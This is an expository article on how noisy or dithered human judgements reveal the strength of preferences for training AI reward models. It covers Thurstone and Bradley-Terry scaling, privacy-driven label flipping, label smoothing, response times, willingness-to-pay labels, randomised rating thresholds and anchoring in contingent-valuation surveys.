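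$$y = \delta \cdot \text{sign}(m + \epsilon + \Lambda)$$

Here $m$ is the latent value and $\epsilon$ is unwanted noise present before the rounding, such as a rater's mood. The dither, $\Lambda$, is uniform between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. The last source of randomness, $\delta$, is usually 1 but sometimes −1, which flips the sign that the rounding produces.

Leaving flips aside, the method multiplies each sign by $\gamma$ and treats the result as an unrounded rating. This works for the same reason as the single-threshold converter of the 1960s. If $m + \epsilon$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, the average of $\gamma y$ over the dither is exactly $m + \epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ then averages to zero like any other rater noise. When extreme values are common, Chen and colleagues first cut them back to a fixed limit, because dither cannot change the sign of a value beyond $\pm\gamma$. This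 limit introduces some bias and makes the error shrink more slowly.

They prove that when the data have no extreme values, their error bound for one-bit data is only a logarithmic factor worse than the best possible with unrounded data. If the table has exactly low rank and there is no other noise, their bound on the mean squared error falls roughly as one over the number of signs, whereas the bound in *1-Bit Matrix Completion* falls as one over the square root of that number. They confirmed the predicted rates on simulated data. They call dither indispensable to the problem and class random flips of the finished sign as a form of corruption.

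Deliberate dither also lets the designer choose the noise. *Matrix Completion from One-Bit Dither Samples* (Eamaz, Yeganegi and Soltanalian, 2023) compares each latent value with several random thresholds and records them, so each answer places the value above or below a known number. In simulations, this recovered the table better than Davenport and colleagues' method. With human raters, the designer would have to introduce the random threshold while the person is still choosing an answer.

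### Flipping labels for privacy

People do add randomness to finished labels, for purposes that have nothing to do with resolution. One is to protect the raters. A choice between two responses can reveal something about the person who made it, such as their politics, and a data breach might expose it. Ray Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, study a remedy called randomised response, which Warner introduced in 1965. Each label is reported truthfully with probability

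$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and flipped otherwise. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, 27% of labels are flipped, so a rater can always plausibly deny the recorded choice.

Randomly flipping signs adds no resolution because it affects all values with the same sign equally. Take two latent values, 0.2 and 0.4, and a threshold at zero. With uniform dither between −1 and 1 added before the threshold, the first value gives a positive sign 60% of the time and the second 70%. Without dither, both values always give a positive sign, and flipping 27% of the signs leaves each value positive 73% of the time.

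Where raters already disagree, flipping labels makes the differences harder to measure. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it shrinks the gap between any two preference shares to 46% of its original size, so separating two shares near 50% takes almost five times as many labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use a stronger form of the data-processing inequality to prove that no method of estimating rewards from labels privatised in this way can avoid the loss of precision. The minimum extra squared error is proportional to $1/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2$, so it is about 270 times as large at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ as at $\varepsilon = 1$.

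If the flip rate is known, a developer can correct for its average effect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, start from the fact that flipping a fraction $\eta$ of labels turns a true preference share $p$ into

$$(1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p)$$

If 90% of labels favor one response, flipping 20% of all labels at random lowers that share to 74%, and the reward difference a Bradley-Terry model infers falls from 2.2 to 1.0. Correcting for the flips restores the 90%. But if raters choose the better response every time, its share is 100% whether their preference is slight or strong. Flipping lowers the share to 80% in both cases, and the correction returns it to 100% in both. The correction can only restore differences that were in the labels before the flipping.

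Swapping the labels in comparison data degrades a reward model's estimates of how much better one response is sooner than it degrades its accuracy at picking the better one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped up to half the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, and trained reward models of two sizes on the results. With the 86-million-parameter model, the chosen response's average lead in score over the rejected one halved when 16% of labels were swapped. With the 2-billion-parameter model, it halved at 33%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the damage.

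Wu also used the damaged models to choose the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels swapped, a model trained on the original labels scored the chosen responses no higher than responses picked at random. Yet the damaged model's own scores for its choices kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew.

### Smoothing and jittering

Label smoothing is a way to stop a model from becoming overconfident. Instead of telling a reward model that A beats B with certainty, the developer sets the target at, say, 90% for A and 10% for B. With a smoothing rate $s$, the loss for one comparison becomes

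$$L = -(1-s)\log\sigma(\Delta) - s\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's lead in reward. This is exactly the average loss that random flipping at rate $s$ would produce, without the random variation. The ordinary loss always falls as $\Delta$ grows, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. With $s = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a lead of 2.2 and rises beyond it. Every label gets the same treatment, so "much better" and "slightly better", once reduced to the same binary label, both become 90%.

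Smoothing can nevertheless make a reward model more accurate. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) describes models that judge generated music. They were trained first on a large set of pseudo-labels and then on real human preferences. With smoothed pseudo-labels, accuracy on real comparisons rose from 75.2% to 77.8% for musical quality and from 71.0% to 74.0% for how well the music followed its instructions. The developers also shortened the first stage of training, so smoothing may account for only part of the gains.

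An improvement like this is compatible with the data-processing inequality, which limits what the best possible method could extract from the labels, because real training falls short of that limit. The unsmoothed music model became confidently wrong when it moved from pseudo-labels to human ones, and smoothing reduced the problem. Statisticians call this regularisation. It helps a model use the information in its labels better, without adding any.

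Jittering solves a numerical problem. Quantile regression, which estimates a median or another percentile instead of an average, can run into trouble when many data points are tied, as whole-number ratings usually are. *Function to randomly perturb a vector* (Koenker) documents a tool for the statistical language R that breaks ties by adding a small random number to each value. The tool is called "dither", although it works on data that are already rounded. One setting adds a number between 0 and 1, so a 3 might become 3.7, and rounding down gives back the 3. The two responses with latent values of 3.2 and 3.4, both rated 3, would no longer be tied, but the better one would rank higher only half the time.

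## How inconsistent choices reveal the strength of a preference

A choice between two responses is a one-bit measurement that records only whether the difference in their quality is above or below zero. A perfectly consistent rater's choices therefore show which response is better, but not by how much.

Noise that enters before the rater chooses reveals how strong a preference is, because it reverses weak preferences more often than strong ones. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 90% with C, the rater probably thinks C is a good deal worse than B.

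In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to the people, or "teachers", whose choices train AI systems. In their example, two teachers compare responses A and B, and A is only slightly better. One teacher is perfectly rational and always picks A, so the system cannot learn how much better A is. The other sometimes mixes up responses of similar value and occasionally picks B, so the system can infer that the gap is small. Barnett and colleagues prove that the estimated rewards converge on the true ones as the number of random comparisons grows without limit, as long as no teacher is perfectly consistent or chooses entirely at random.

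### Thurstone's scale

Psychologists have measured preferences in this way since the 1920s. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), considered a person who repeatedly compares two samples of handwriting. The impression each sample makes varies from one viewing to the next, so the person sometimes prefers the sample that usually seems worse. Thurstone defined the scale of excellence so that these impressions follow a normal distribution, and measured distances on it in standard deviations.

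In the simplest version, the impressions of every sample vary independently and by the same amount, $\sigma$. The difference between two impressions then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, which gives

$$S_A - S_B = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\, z(p)$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the average positions of the two samples, and $p$ is the share of comparisons that A wins. A share $p$ of a normal distribution lies below the point $z(p)$ standard deviations above the mean. A win rate of 60% therefore means the samples are 0.36$\sigma$ apart, and 90% means they are 1.81$\sigma$ apart.

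This version needs one person to judge each pair many times. Thurstone thought that many people could each judge the pair once instead, as long as the group was "not split in some curious way with prejudices".

Bradley and Terry's formula follows from the same reasoning with a slightly different curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by assuming that the difference between the two responses' scores varies from one judgement to the next. The difference follows a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal but has heavier tails, and its centre is the true gap. If $d$ is that gap and $s$ is the scale of the noise, the formula rearranges to

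$$d = s\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The version that developers use to train reward models sets $s$ to 1. A 60% win rate then means a gap of 0.41, and a 90% win rate means a gap of 2.20, more than five times as large.

The equation has no finite solution when A wins every time. If A wins ten comparisons out of ten and $s = 1$, the training loss over the ten is 1.27 if the estimated gap is 2, 0.18 if it is 4 and 0.003 if it is 8, so a larger gap always fits better. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that one-sided labels could in principle push estimated gaps towards infinity unless something in the training limits them. Yet the true gap might be modest, since a response with a true win rate of 75% has a 6% chance of winning ten times in a row.

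### The best amount of noise

As in Davenport and colleagues' simulation, the best amount of noise lies between too little and too much. Its size follows from how much one comparison reveals about the gap, a quantity that statisticians call the Fisher information. For a single choice, it is the square of the rate at which the win probability changes with the gap, divided by the variance of the choice. The win probability changes at the rate $p(1-p)/s$, and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so

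$$I(d) = \frac{\left[p(1-p)/s\right]^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2}$$

With $n$ comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,I(d)}$.

Now hold the gap fixed and vary the noise. Writing $x$ for $d/s$ turns the information into $x^2 p(1-p)/d^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the condition

$$x \tanh\frac{x}{2} = 2$$

The solution is $x \approx 2.4$, where the better response wins about 92% of the time and the standard deviation of the noise is about three quarters of the gap. The answer depends only slightly on the shape of the noise. With Thurstone's normal distribution, the best win rate is about 94%.

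The table shows how many comparisons would reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gap, if the noise is logistic and its scale is known.

| Win rate of the better response | Noise scale $s$, as a multiple of the gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5.0 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 2,530 |
| 75% | 0.91 | 440 |
| 92% | 0.42 | 230 |
| 99% | 0.22 | 480 |
| 99.9% | 0.14 | 2,100 |

When the win rate is between 75% and 99%, the number of comparisons needed is at most about twice the minimum. This matters because nobody knows the gap in advance, and the same level of noise has to be used for pairs with different gaps. Noise that is ideal for a gap of 1 gives a win rate of 56% for a gap of 0.1 and practically 100% for a gap of 5.

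Even at the best level of noise, a handful of comparisons is not enough to estimate the gap reliably. With ten comparisons, the better response has a 42% chance of winning them all, which would make the estimated gap infinite. With fifty, that chance falls to about 1%.

Thurstone gave more weight to a win rate of 55% than to one of 99%. This is consistent with the table because he held the noise fixed and asked how accurately each win rate places two samples on the scale. Near 99%, a tiny change in the win rate implies a large change in distance, so by that measure the 55% rate gets almost nine times the weight. But a 55% rate also implies a very small distance, so its error is large compared with the distance itself.

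*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) gives an example in which asking a noisy rater is sometimes more informative than asking a consistent one. A system has to recommend one of two conferences, and the right choice depends on how much more relevant application papers are than benchmark papers. One conference is better if an application paper is worth 8, and the other is better if it is worth 6. The system can question three professors: one answers at random, one is very noisy, and one is almost perfectly consistent. The random answers carry no information. The consistent professor would prefer the application paper at either value, so that preference does little to help the system choose between the conferences.

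However, that professor's noise scale is 100, many times the difference being measured. Under the logistic model, moving the value from 6 to 8 changes the share of answers favouring the application paper by only half a percentage point. The system would need about 40,000 answers to detect this change at two standard errors.

If the goal is only to learn which response is better, any noise is harmful. A consistent rater identifies the better response with a single comparison. At a win rate of 92%, a single comparison picks the wrong response 8% of the time, and a majority vote among three comparisons still does so 2% of the time. Barnett and colleagues warn that the measure of progress can hide this trade-off. Some methods score a rater's answer by how many candidate reward functions it rules out, which favours the most consistent raters even when the resulting reward estimate is no more accurate.

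The strength of a preference matters when a system has to weigh one outcome against another. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of choosing between a risky action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and a safe one that is always mediocre. Deciding whether the risk is worth taking requires knowing how much people prefer one outcome to another, not just which one they prefer.

### Noisy choosers in simulation

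Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, ran the broadest test of whether imperfect choices can be more informative than perfect ones. They used simulated people because experimenters cannot assign a type of irrationality to a volunteer, and have no independent record of a volunteer's true preferences to check an estimate against.

Each simulated person moved among ten states by choosing between two actions at every step, with partly random results. Three of the states could each carry a reward of one of four sizes, making 64 possible combinations. A program used between 3 and 30 observed steps to calculate the probability of each combination. Chan and colleagues scored the program by the probability it assigned to the true combination, and repeated the test in 20 randomly generated worlds.

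They compared a perfectly rational person with eight kinds of irrational one. The kind closest to a rater with random noise was the Boltzmann-rational person, who is more likely to choose an action the better it is, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Others were too optimistic, overestimated their control over chance events, or looked only a few steps ahead. In this first test, the program had a correct model of how the person made choices.

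For seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at least one degree of it gave better estimates than perfect rationality. The exception was distorted perception of gains and losses. With 30 steps, optimism gave the best results, followed by the illusion of control and then Boltzmann noise. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, gave worse estimates than perfect rationality.

Optimism and short-sightedness are systematic errors rather than random noise, so only the Boltzmann result is directly relevant to dither. A second simulation, on a small grid with two rewards and several holes to avoid, shows the mechanism more clearly. A rational person behaves the same whether both rewards are worth 1 or both are worth 4. A Boltzmann-rational person makes fewer mistakes when the rewards are larger, so the frequency of mistakes indicates how large the rewards are.

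Chan and colleagues also prove that the advantage can reach its maximum. Suppose a better action is worth 1, 2 or 3 more than the alternative. A rational person picks it every time, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person with a noise scale of 1 picks it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time. Anyone who knows the percentage can work out the gap exactly, while the rational person's choices reveal nothing about its size. The theorem assumes the observer knows the percentage, but a real observer has to estimate it from repeated choices, and the earlier table shows what that requires.

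A third simulation found the same effect in a more realistic task, merging a car into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four reward settings, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which setting was true. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching the three-step drivers removed about half of the program's uncertainty about the reward.

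These gains all depend on a correct model of the person. Chan and colleagues repeated the estimation with a program that assumed Boltzmann noise however the person behaved. The estimates became so poor that the program's initial guess, made without any behavioural data, was sometimes more accurate. Using the wrong model made a much larger difference to accuracy than the kind of irrationality did. On the grid, for instance, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a distant one lies beyond the planning horizon. A program that assumes random noise infers that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

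In many cases, a program that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree of it still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, since the robot could then learn more from them, but they did not test the idea on real people.

### The shape and scale of the noise

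With human raters, the noise distribution is an assumption, and the estimated gaps depend on it. The table shows the gap each win rate implies under four noise distributions, as a multiple of the gap at a 60% win rate.

| Shape of the noise | Gap at a 90% win rate | Gap at a 99% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Normal | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Logistic | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 9.5 | 98 |

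The order of the gaps is the same in every row, and the first three shapes roughly agree at 90%. At 99%, the estimate depends mostly on the assumption about rare, large errors.

Economists have had a similar dispute about happiness surveys, in which people call themselves, for example, very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that such answers can almost never establish even which of two groups is happier on average. The usual statistical models rank the groups only by assuming a distribution for the underlying happiness, and a different distribution can reverse the ranking. Bond and Lang show, for instance, that whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a normal or a log-normal distribution. The same objection applies to averages of star ratings, because the distances between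 levels are equally arbitrary.

Paired comparisons allow a partial check of the distribution's assumed shape. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Thurstone proposed this test and reported that a rectangular distribution, in which all impressions within a range are equally likely, fitted experimental data badly.

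Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply. If A beats B two times out of three, and B beats C two times out of three, then A should beat C by odds of four to one, or 80% of the time. A developer can test this by measuring all three win rates. But the test barely distinguishes the logistic noise that the model assumes from normal noise, which would give 80.5%. If the first two win rates are 90%, the third should be 98.8% with logistic noise and 99.5% with normal noise, and it takes about a thousand comparisons of A with C to tell those apart.

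A wrong assumption harms predictions of choices less than estimates of strength. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the model whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often, even if no Bradley-Terry model fits the data exactly. The largest score gaps can still be badly wrong when the win rates match closely, because with a gap of either 5 or 8, the better response is predicted to win more than 99% of the time.

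Win rates also cannot reveal the scale of the noise. They depend only on $d/s$, so doubling every gap and the noise together changes none of them. The unknown scale matters unless developers compare gaps only with each other and the noise is the same throughout. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so a developer comparing the value of improvements on different prompts has only the noise as a common unit. That unit changes if impressions of some responses vary more than others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, two pairs have the same 71% win rate although one gap is 50% larger than the other.

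Deliberately added noise has an advantage here because its designer knows its shape and scale. If the designer could add Chen and colleagues' uniform dither, which ranges from −5 to 5, to a rater's sense of the gap, a gap of 1 would give a 60% win rate and a gap of 4 would give 90%. The shape of the rater's own noise would not matter as long as it never pushed the perceived gap outside that range, and the win rate would measure the gap in units the designer had chosen.

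### When the better response always wins

Whitfill and Slocum raise an objection that would remain even if the curve were better known. Almost everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to an otherwise identical answer with one, and almost everyone will prefer accurate medical information to dangerous advice. A model that infers strength of preference from win rates will therefore treat the two improvements as equally important.

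Part of the explanation is that the amount of noise also differs from pair to pair. Thurstone allowed for a rater's impressions of two texts to rise and fall together, as they would if the texts differed by only one word. A generous mood then raises both impressions equally, so little noise remains in the difference between them, and even a trivial gap produces a win rate close to 100%. Adding wide noise of a known scale before the choice would in principle distinguish a trivial gap from a serious one. The objection still applies to ordinary choices, which lack this added noise.

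Thurstone's practice suggests another remedy for large gaps: compare only items that people sometimes confuse. If A always beats Z, an experimenter can place several samples between them in quality, measure each small gap and add up the results. This works for handwriting, where intermediate samples are easy to find, but it is harder to say what would lie halfway between accurate and dangerous medical advice.

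Whitfill and Slocum avoid the problem by measuring strength directly, using 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgements. Five labellers stated how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, although no money changed hands. They estimated that naming an amount made each judgement 6% to 10% slower. Their answers seem sensible in the two cases that Whitfill and Slocum print. One labeller gave a high value, 6.34, for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures. The low value, 0.13, was for replacing an explanation of the term "nuclear family" with a somewhat more formal one.

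Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the payments and another on choices alone, then used both to predict payments for new pairs. The first model's mean squared error was 56% lower, which shows that the payments contain a consistent signal that the choices did not supply. But the comparison exaggerates the advantage of payment data, because both models had to predict payments and only the first was trained on them.

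They also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This evidence is weaker, since the model assumes a logistic distribution only for how judgements of a single pair vary. The payments combine pairs with different gaps, and the model does not restrict how those gaps are spread.

In a more direct test, labellers said which of two simplified models they preferred overall. The models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could take in all the differences at once. Training on payments favoured a model that the labeller preferred or considered equally good in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Counting ties as right for both, training on payments was right in 44 of these and training on choices in 16.

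With full-sized training, the model gave the preferred response to new prompts about equally often whether it was trained on payments (51.6%) or choices (51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each prompt by what people would pay for the better answer, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on payments therefore helped mainly on prompts where people valued the better answer more, while training on choices did better on differences of style.

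### Pairs that raters judge only once

Most preference datasets contain a single choice for each pair, and Whitfill and Slocum are right that one choice is not enough to calculate a win rate. But a reward model combines information across pairs by learning from features that many responses share. Davenport and colleagues similarly recovered film ratings from one sign per cell by assuming that the ratings table had low rank.

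Shared features can reveal the relative strength of preferences even without noise. Suppose a response's reward is its accuracy plus some multiple of its style, and a perfectly consistent rater compares many pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other has better style. If the rater gives up a point of accuracy whenever the gain in style exceeds three points, and never otherwise, then a point of accuracy is worth three points of style. A reward model can then calculate the relative size of every other reward gap. The varied pairs replace dither by placing the threshold at many different points. The choices still cannot determine the overall scale, because doubling all the rewards would not change any choice.

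A simulation by Kaufmann and colleagues suggests that noise may add little in such a setting. They generated items with 20 random attributes and calculated each item's true reward with a randomly constructed neural network. They then trained a small Bradley-Terry model on 50 comparisons, under three different assumptions about how people choose:

- The simulated rater always picked the better item.
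- The rater followed the Bradley-Terry model, with noise.
- The rater followed a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a limit that triggers a choice.

In both noisy conditions, the rater picked the worse item about 8% of the time.

Kaufmann and colleagues measured the correlation between the true and estimated sizes of the gaps, where 0 means the model has learned nothing about strength and 1 is a perfect match. Averaged over 100 runs, the correlation was 0.53 with noise-free choices, 0.53 with Bradley-Terry noise and 0.50 with drift-diffusion noise. The differences are within the margin of error. Learning strength therefore did not require noise, and noise did not seriously hinder it.

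Their explanation is that the model has to assign consistent rewards to all items, and that neural networks tend to give similar items similar rewards. These constraints also stop the estimated gaps from growing without limit. The measure favours the noise-free condition to some extent, since a correlation ignores the overall scale, which noise would have helped to determine. The result does not contradict Whitfill and Slocum's proof that comparisons alone cannot identify the best model. In the proof, people can value improvements on each prompt in any way, whereas the simulation applies one smooth reward function to everything. Kaufmann and colleagues caution that a dataset comparing poems only with poems and code only with code gives a model no firm basis for comparing a poem with code.

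Decision time also indicates how strong a preference is, because people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model in which the gap equals the average choice divided by the average decision time, with A counted as 1 and B as −1. In suitable units, as the gap grows from 3 to 6, the win rate rises only from 99.8% to 99.999%, but the average decision time halves.

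Decision times are therefore most useful for the large gaps that win rates hardly distinguish. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of a linear reward model trained only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that their method avoids this growth. For a single pair with a gap of 3, their formulas imply that choices alone need about 34 times as many comparisons to reach the same precision. This assumes that the drift-diffusion model is correct and that the experimenter can separate decision time from reading time.

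Kaufmann and colleagues make a weaker assumption. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger reward gaps. In the simulation, this raised the correlation to 0.67 with noise-free choices, 0.68 with Bradley-Terry noise and 0.56 with drift-diffusion noise.

Response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tried them on MultiPref, a real language dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. The annotators also had to explain and grade their preferences, which may have obscured the time they spent on the choice itself. Using the strength they stated, "slight" or "clear", raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. Ranking the pairs by how much the four people agreed raised it by 3.0 points, and matched the accuracy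 of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs. Four judgements measure agreement only coarsely, but ResponseRank requires only a ranking of the pairs.

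## Randomised scales and thresholds for human raters

In the choices described above, the noise came from the raters, so nobody knew its exact size. A designer cannot add a measured amount of noise to someone's judgement, as an engineer can add a voltage to a signal, but can randomise the threshold in the question instead. If a converter's threshold is 3.5 and the noise is 0.2, the output switches from 3 to 4 at an input of 3.3, just as it would with a threshold of 3.3 and no noise. A random threshold is therefore a form of dither whose size the designer knows.

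### Moving the boundaries of a rating scale

The method closest to a dithered converter keeps the five-point scale and moves its boundaries. Normally, a response gets a 4 if its latent value is above 3.5. For each rating, the interface could draw a random shift between −0.5 and 0.5, move every boundary by that amount, and show the rater the new boundaries. A response at 3.4 then gets a 4 when the shift is below −0.1, which happens 40% of the time, and a 3 otherwise, so its ratings average 3.4. If the interface records the shifts, an analyst can add each one to its rating, as in subtractive dither.

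This works only if raters follow the moving boundaries. A rater who keeps using 3.5 as the boundary between 3 and 4 gives a 3 every time. If half the ratings follow the shifted boundaries and half ignore them, the average settles at 3.2, and collecting more ratings won't correct it. Adding the recorded shifts to ratings that ignored them only makes the finished labels noisier.

Raters differ from one another by far more than these shifts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality on the same scale from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at the two extremes ranged from 10% to 81%. People who interpret a fixed scale so differently probably won't adjust to boundaries that move by a few tenths of a point between items.

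Raters would find it harder to ignore a change to the options themselves. Half the raters could choose from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half from 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A response worth 3.4 would get a 3 from the first group and a 3.5 from the second. The combined average would be 3.25, an error of 0.15 instead of the 0.4 from the whole-number scale alone. But a single scale with half points would give every rater the finer options, so splitting the raters makes sense only if there is a reason to keep the list short.

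A simulation of star ratings shows how ordinary quality control could undo the benefit of noise. In *The effect of discrete vs. continuous-valued ratings on reputation and ranking systems*, Medo and Wakeling (2010) created 1,000 users and 1,000 items with true qualities between 1 and 5. Each user rated about a tenth of the items, misjudging their quality by random amounts before rounding to whole stars. When users made no errors, every method of combining the ratings was very inaccurate. Accuracy improved as the errors grew, although some methods became less accurate when the errors were large.

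One method gave the most weight to users whose ratings were closest to the estimated quality. It did worse than a plain average when no user's errors exceeded about two stars, because it gave less weight to the noisy users whose ratings cancelled the rounding error. A developer who varies the boundaries between raters would have the same problem if they dropped raters for disagreeing with others without accounting for the boundaries each rater saw.

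### Asking whether a response is worth more than a random number

A yes-or-no question states the threshold, so the rater needs no category boundaries. Suppose a response has a latent value of 6.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. The interface draws a number $t$, equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, and asks whether the response deserves more than $t$. A consistent rater says yes to every threshold below 6.3, which is 63% of them, so ten times the share of yes answers gives the latent value. The single-threshold converter of the 1960s worked the same way.

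With 100 random thresholds, the standard error is

$$10\sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{100}} \approx 0.48$$

All of this error comes from the random draw of thresholds, since a consistent rater always gives the same answer to the same threshold. One set of 100 thresholds might have 58 below 6.3, and another might have 68.

Recording the thresholds removes most of the error. The latent value must lie between the highest threshold that got a yes and the lowest that got a no. The gaps between 100 random thresholds average about 0.1, but the latent value is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, so the gap that contains it averages about 0.2. Spacing the thresholds evenly, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 9.95, narrows that gap to 0.1. 63 of them are then below 6.3, so the share of yes answers gives the right result even without the recorded thresholds.

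Choosing each threshold based on the previous answers is far more efficient. Suppose the rater says the response is worth more than 5. The next threshold is then 7.5, halfway up the remaining range. If the rater says the response is worth less than that, the third threshold is 6.25. Ten such questions shrink the range to $10/2^{10}$, or about 0.01, and in this example place the value between 6.299 and 6.309.

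These brackets depend on perfectly consistent answers. In practice, a designer would have to ask different people most of the 100 questions, because anyone who answers several about the same response will remember their earlier answers. Since people's opinions differ, the last column of the table assumes that their impressions of the response are normally distributed around 6.3, with a standard deviation of 1.

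| Method | Questions | Consistent answers | Impressions that vary by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of yes answers, random thresholds | 100 | Standard error 0.48 | Standard error 0.48 |
| Random thresholds, recorded | 100 | Bracket about 0.2 wide | Standard error 0.24 |
| Share of yes answers, evenly spaced thresholds | 100 | Bracket 0.1 wide | Standard error 0.24 |
| Repeated halving | 10 | Bracket 0.01 wide | 20% chance of an early error of at least 1.2 |
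| Rating in whole numbers | 100 | Always 6, an error of 0.3 | Standard error 0.10 |

When impressions vary, some yes answers come from higher thresholds than some no answers, so no threshold separates the two groups. An analyst who has a record of the thresholds can instead fit a curve to the share of yes answers, which falls as the threshold rises. Evenly spaced thresholds give the same precision without fitting a curve, so there is little reason to draw them at random. The designer only needs to randomise which person gets which threshold.

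Inconsistency harms halving most, because halving never returns to a range that an earlier answer ruled out. If the rater's impression is below 5 at the first question, the final estimate cannot exceed 5. About one time in five, one of the first two answers will be wrong in this way.

With 100 questions, asking for a whole number is more than twice as precise as any of the threshold methods, once impressions vary enough that people's answers round to different numbers. Threshold questions are therefore worthwhile only if people answer them more reliably than they name numbers.

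The tables of ratings described earlier can be reconstructed without recorded thresholds. In *Matrix Completion via Scalar Quantization*, Eamaz, Yeganegi and Soltanalian (2023) prove limits on the error of a reconstructed low-rank table both when the analyst knows every dither value and when they know only the range of a uniform dither.

### Random prices in economic surveys

Survey economists have used random thresholds for decades to value things that have no market price, such as a lake or a rare species. Their method is called contingent valuation. In its referendum format, the survey asks each household whether it would pay a stated price, and different households receive different prices at random. The share of yes answers falls as the price rises, and the area under that curve is the average amount people would pay:

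$$E[W] = \int_0^\infty P(\text{yes} \mid t)\,dt$$

Here $W$ is a household's willingness to pay and $t$ is the price. If the prices are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and nobody would pay more than $100, the integral is $100 times the share of yes answers. But if one household in ten would pay $300, the survey counts each of them as $100, and the average comes out $20 too low. The random thresholds have to cover the full range of values, just as dither has to carry every input across a converter's threshold.

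The format works well when people know what something is worth to them. *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms* describes experiments that assigned values to the participants, so the experimenters could check the answers against those values. Yes-or-no questions produced the fewest mismatches of the formats tested, and the participants voted the same way whether the payments were real or hypothetical.

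*Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that the random assignment of prices to questionnaires can itself shift the final estimate, as in the example of the 100 random thresholds.

Anchoring is a more serious problem, because a larger sample doesn't reduce it. People who are unsure of a value tend to treat any number in the question as a clue. Green, Jacowitz and colleagues asked visitors to a San Francisco science museum how much they would give each year to save 50,000 seabirds from oil spills (*Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, 1998). Visitors who were given no price offered $64 on average. Others first said whether they would pay a stated price, and then named the most they would pay. They offered an average of $20 when the stated price was $5, and $143 when it was $400. Between those two prices, each extra dollar in the question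 raised the average answer by about 31 cents.

The yes-or-no answers were affected too. They produced systematically higher estimates than the amounts people named unprompted, so some people must have accepted prices above what they would have offered themselves. The same pattern appeared when people estimated facts instead of values. Green and colleagues therefore attribute it to anchoring rather than any incentive to answer strategically, and call the single-price format "highly vulnerable to anchoring".

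### What anchoring does to ratings

The harm from anchoring depends on the design. Suppose the threshold pulls a rater's judgement 30% of the way towards itself. A threshold of 9 raises a latent value of 6.3 to 7.1, which is still below 9, and a threshold of 2 lowers it to 5.0, which is still above 2. A consistent rater would therefore give the same answers as without the pull, but an inconsistent one would make more mistakes because the judgement is closer to the threshold.

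The seabird results show that real anchoring isn't always so harmless. Some people may also say yes just to be agreeable. If one answer in ten is an automatic yes, the share of yes answers for the response at 6.3 rises from 63% to 67%. The estimate then settles at 6.7, and collecting more answers won't correct it.

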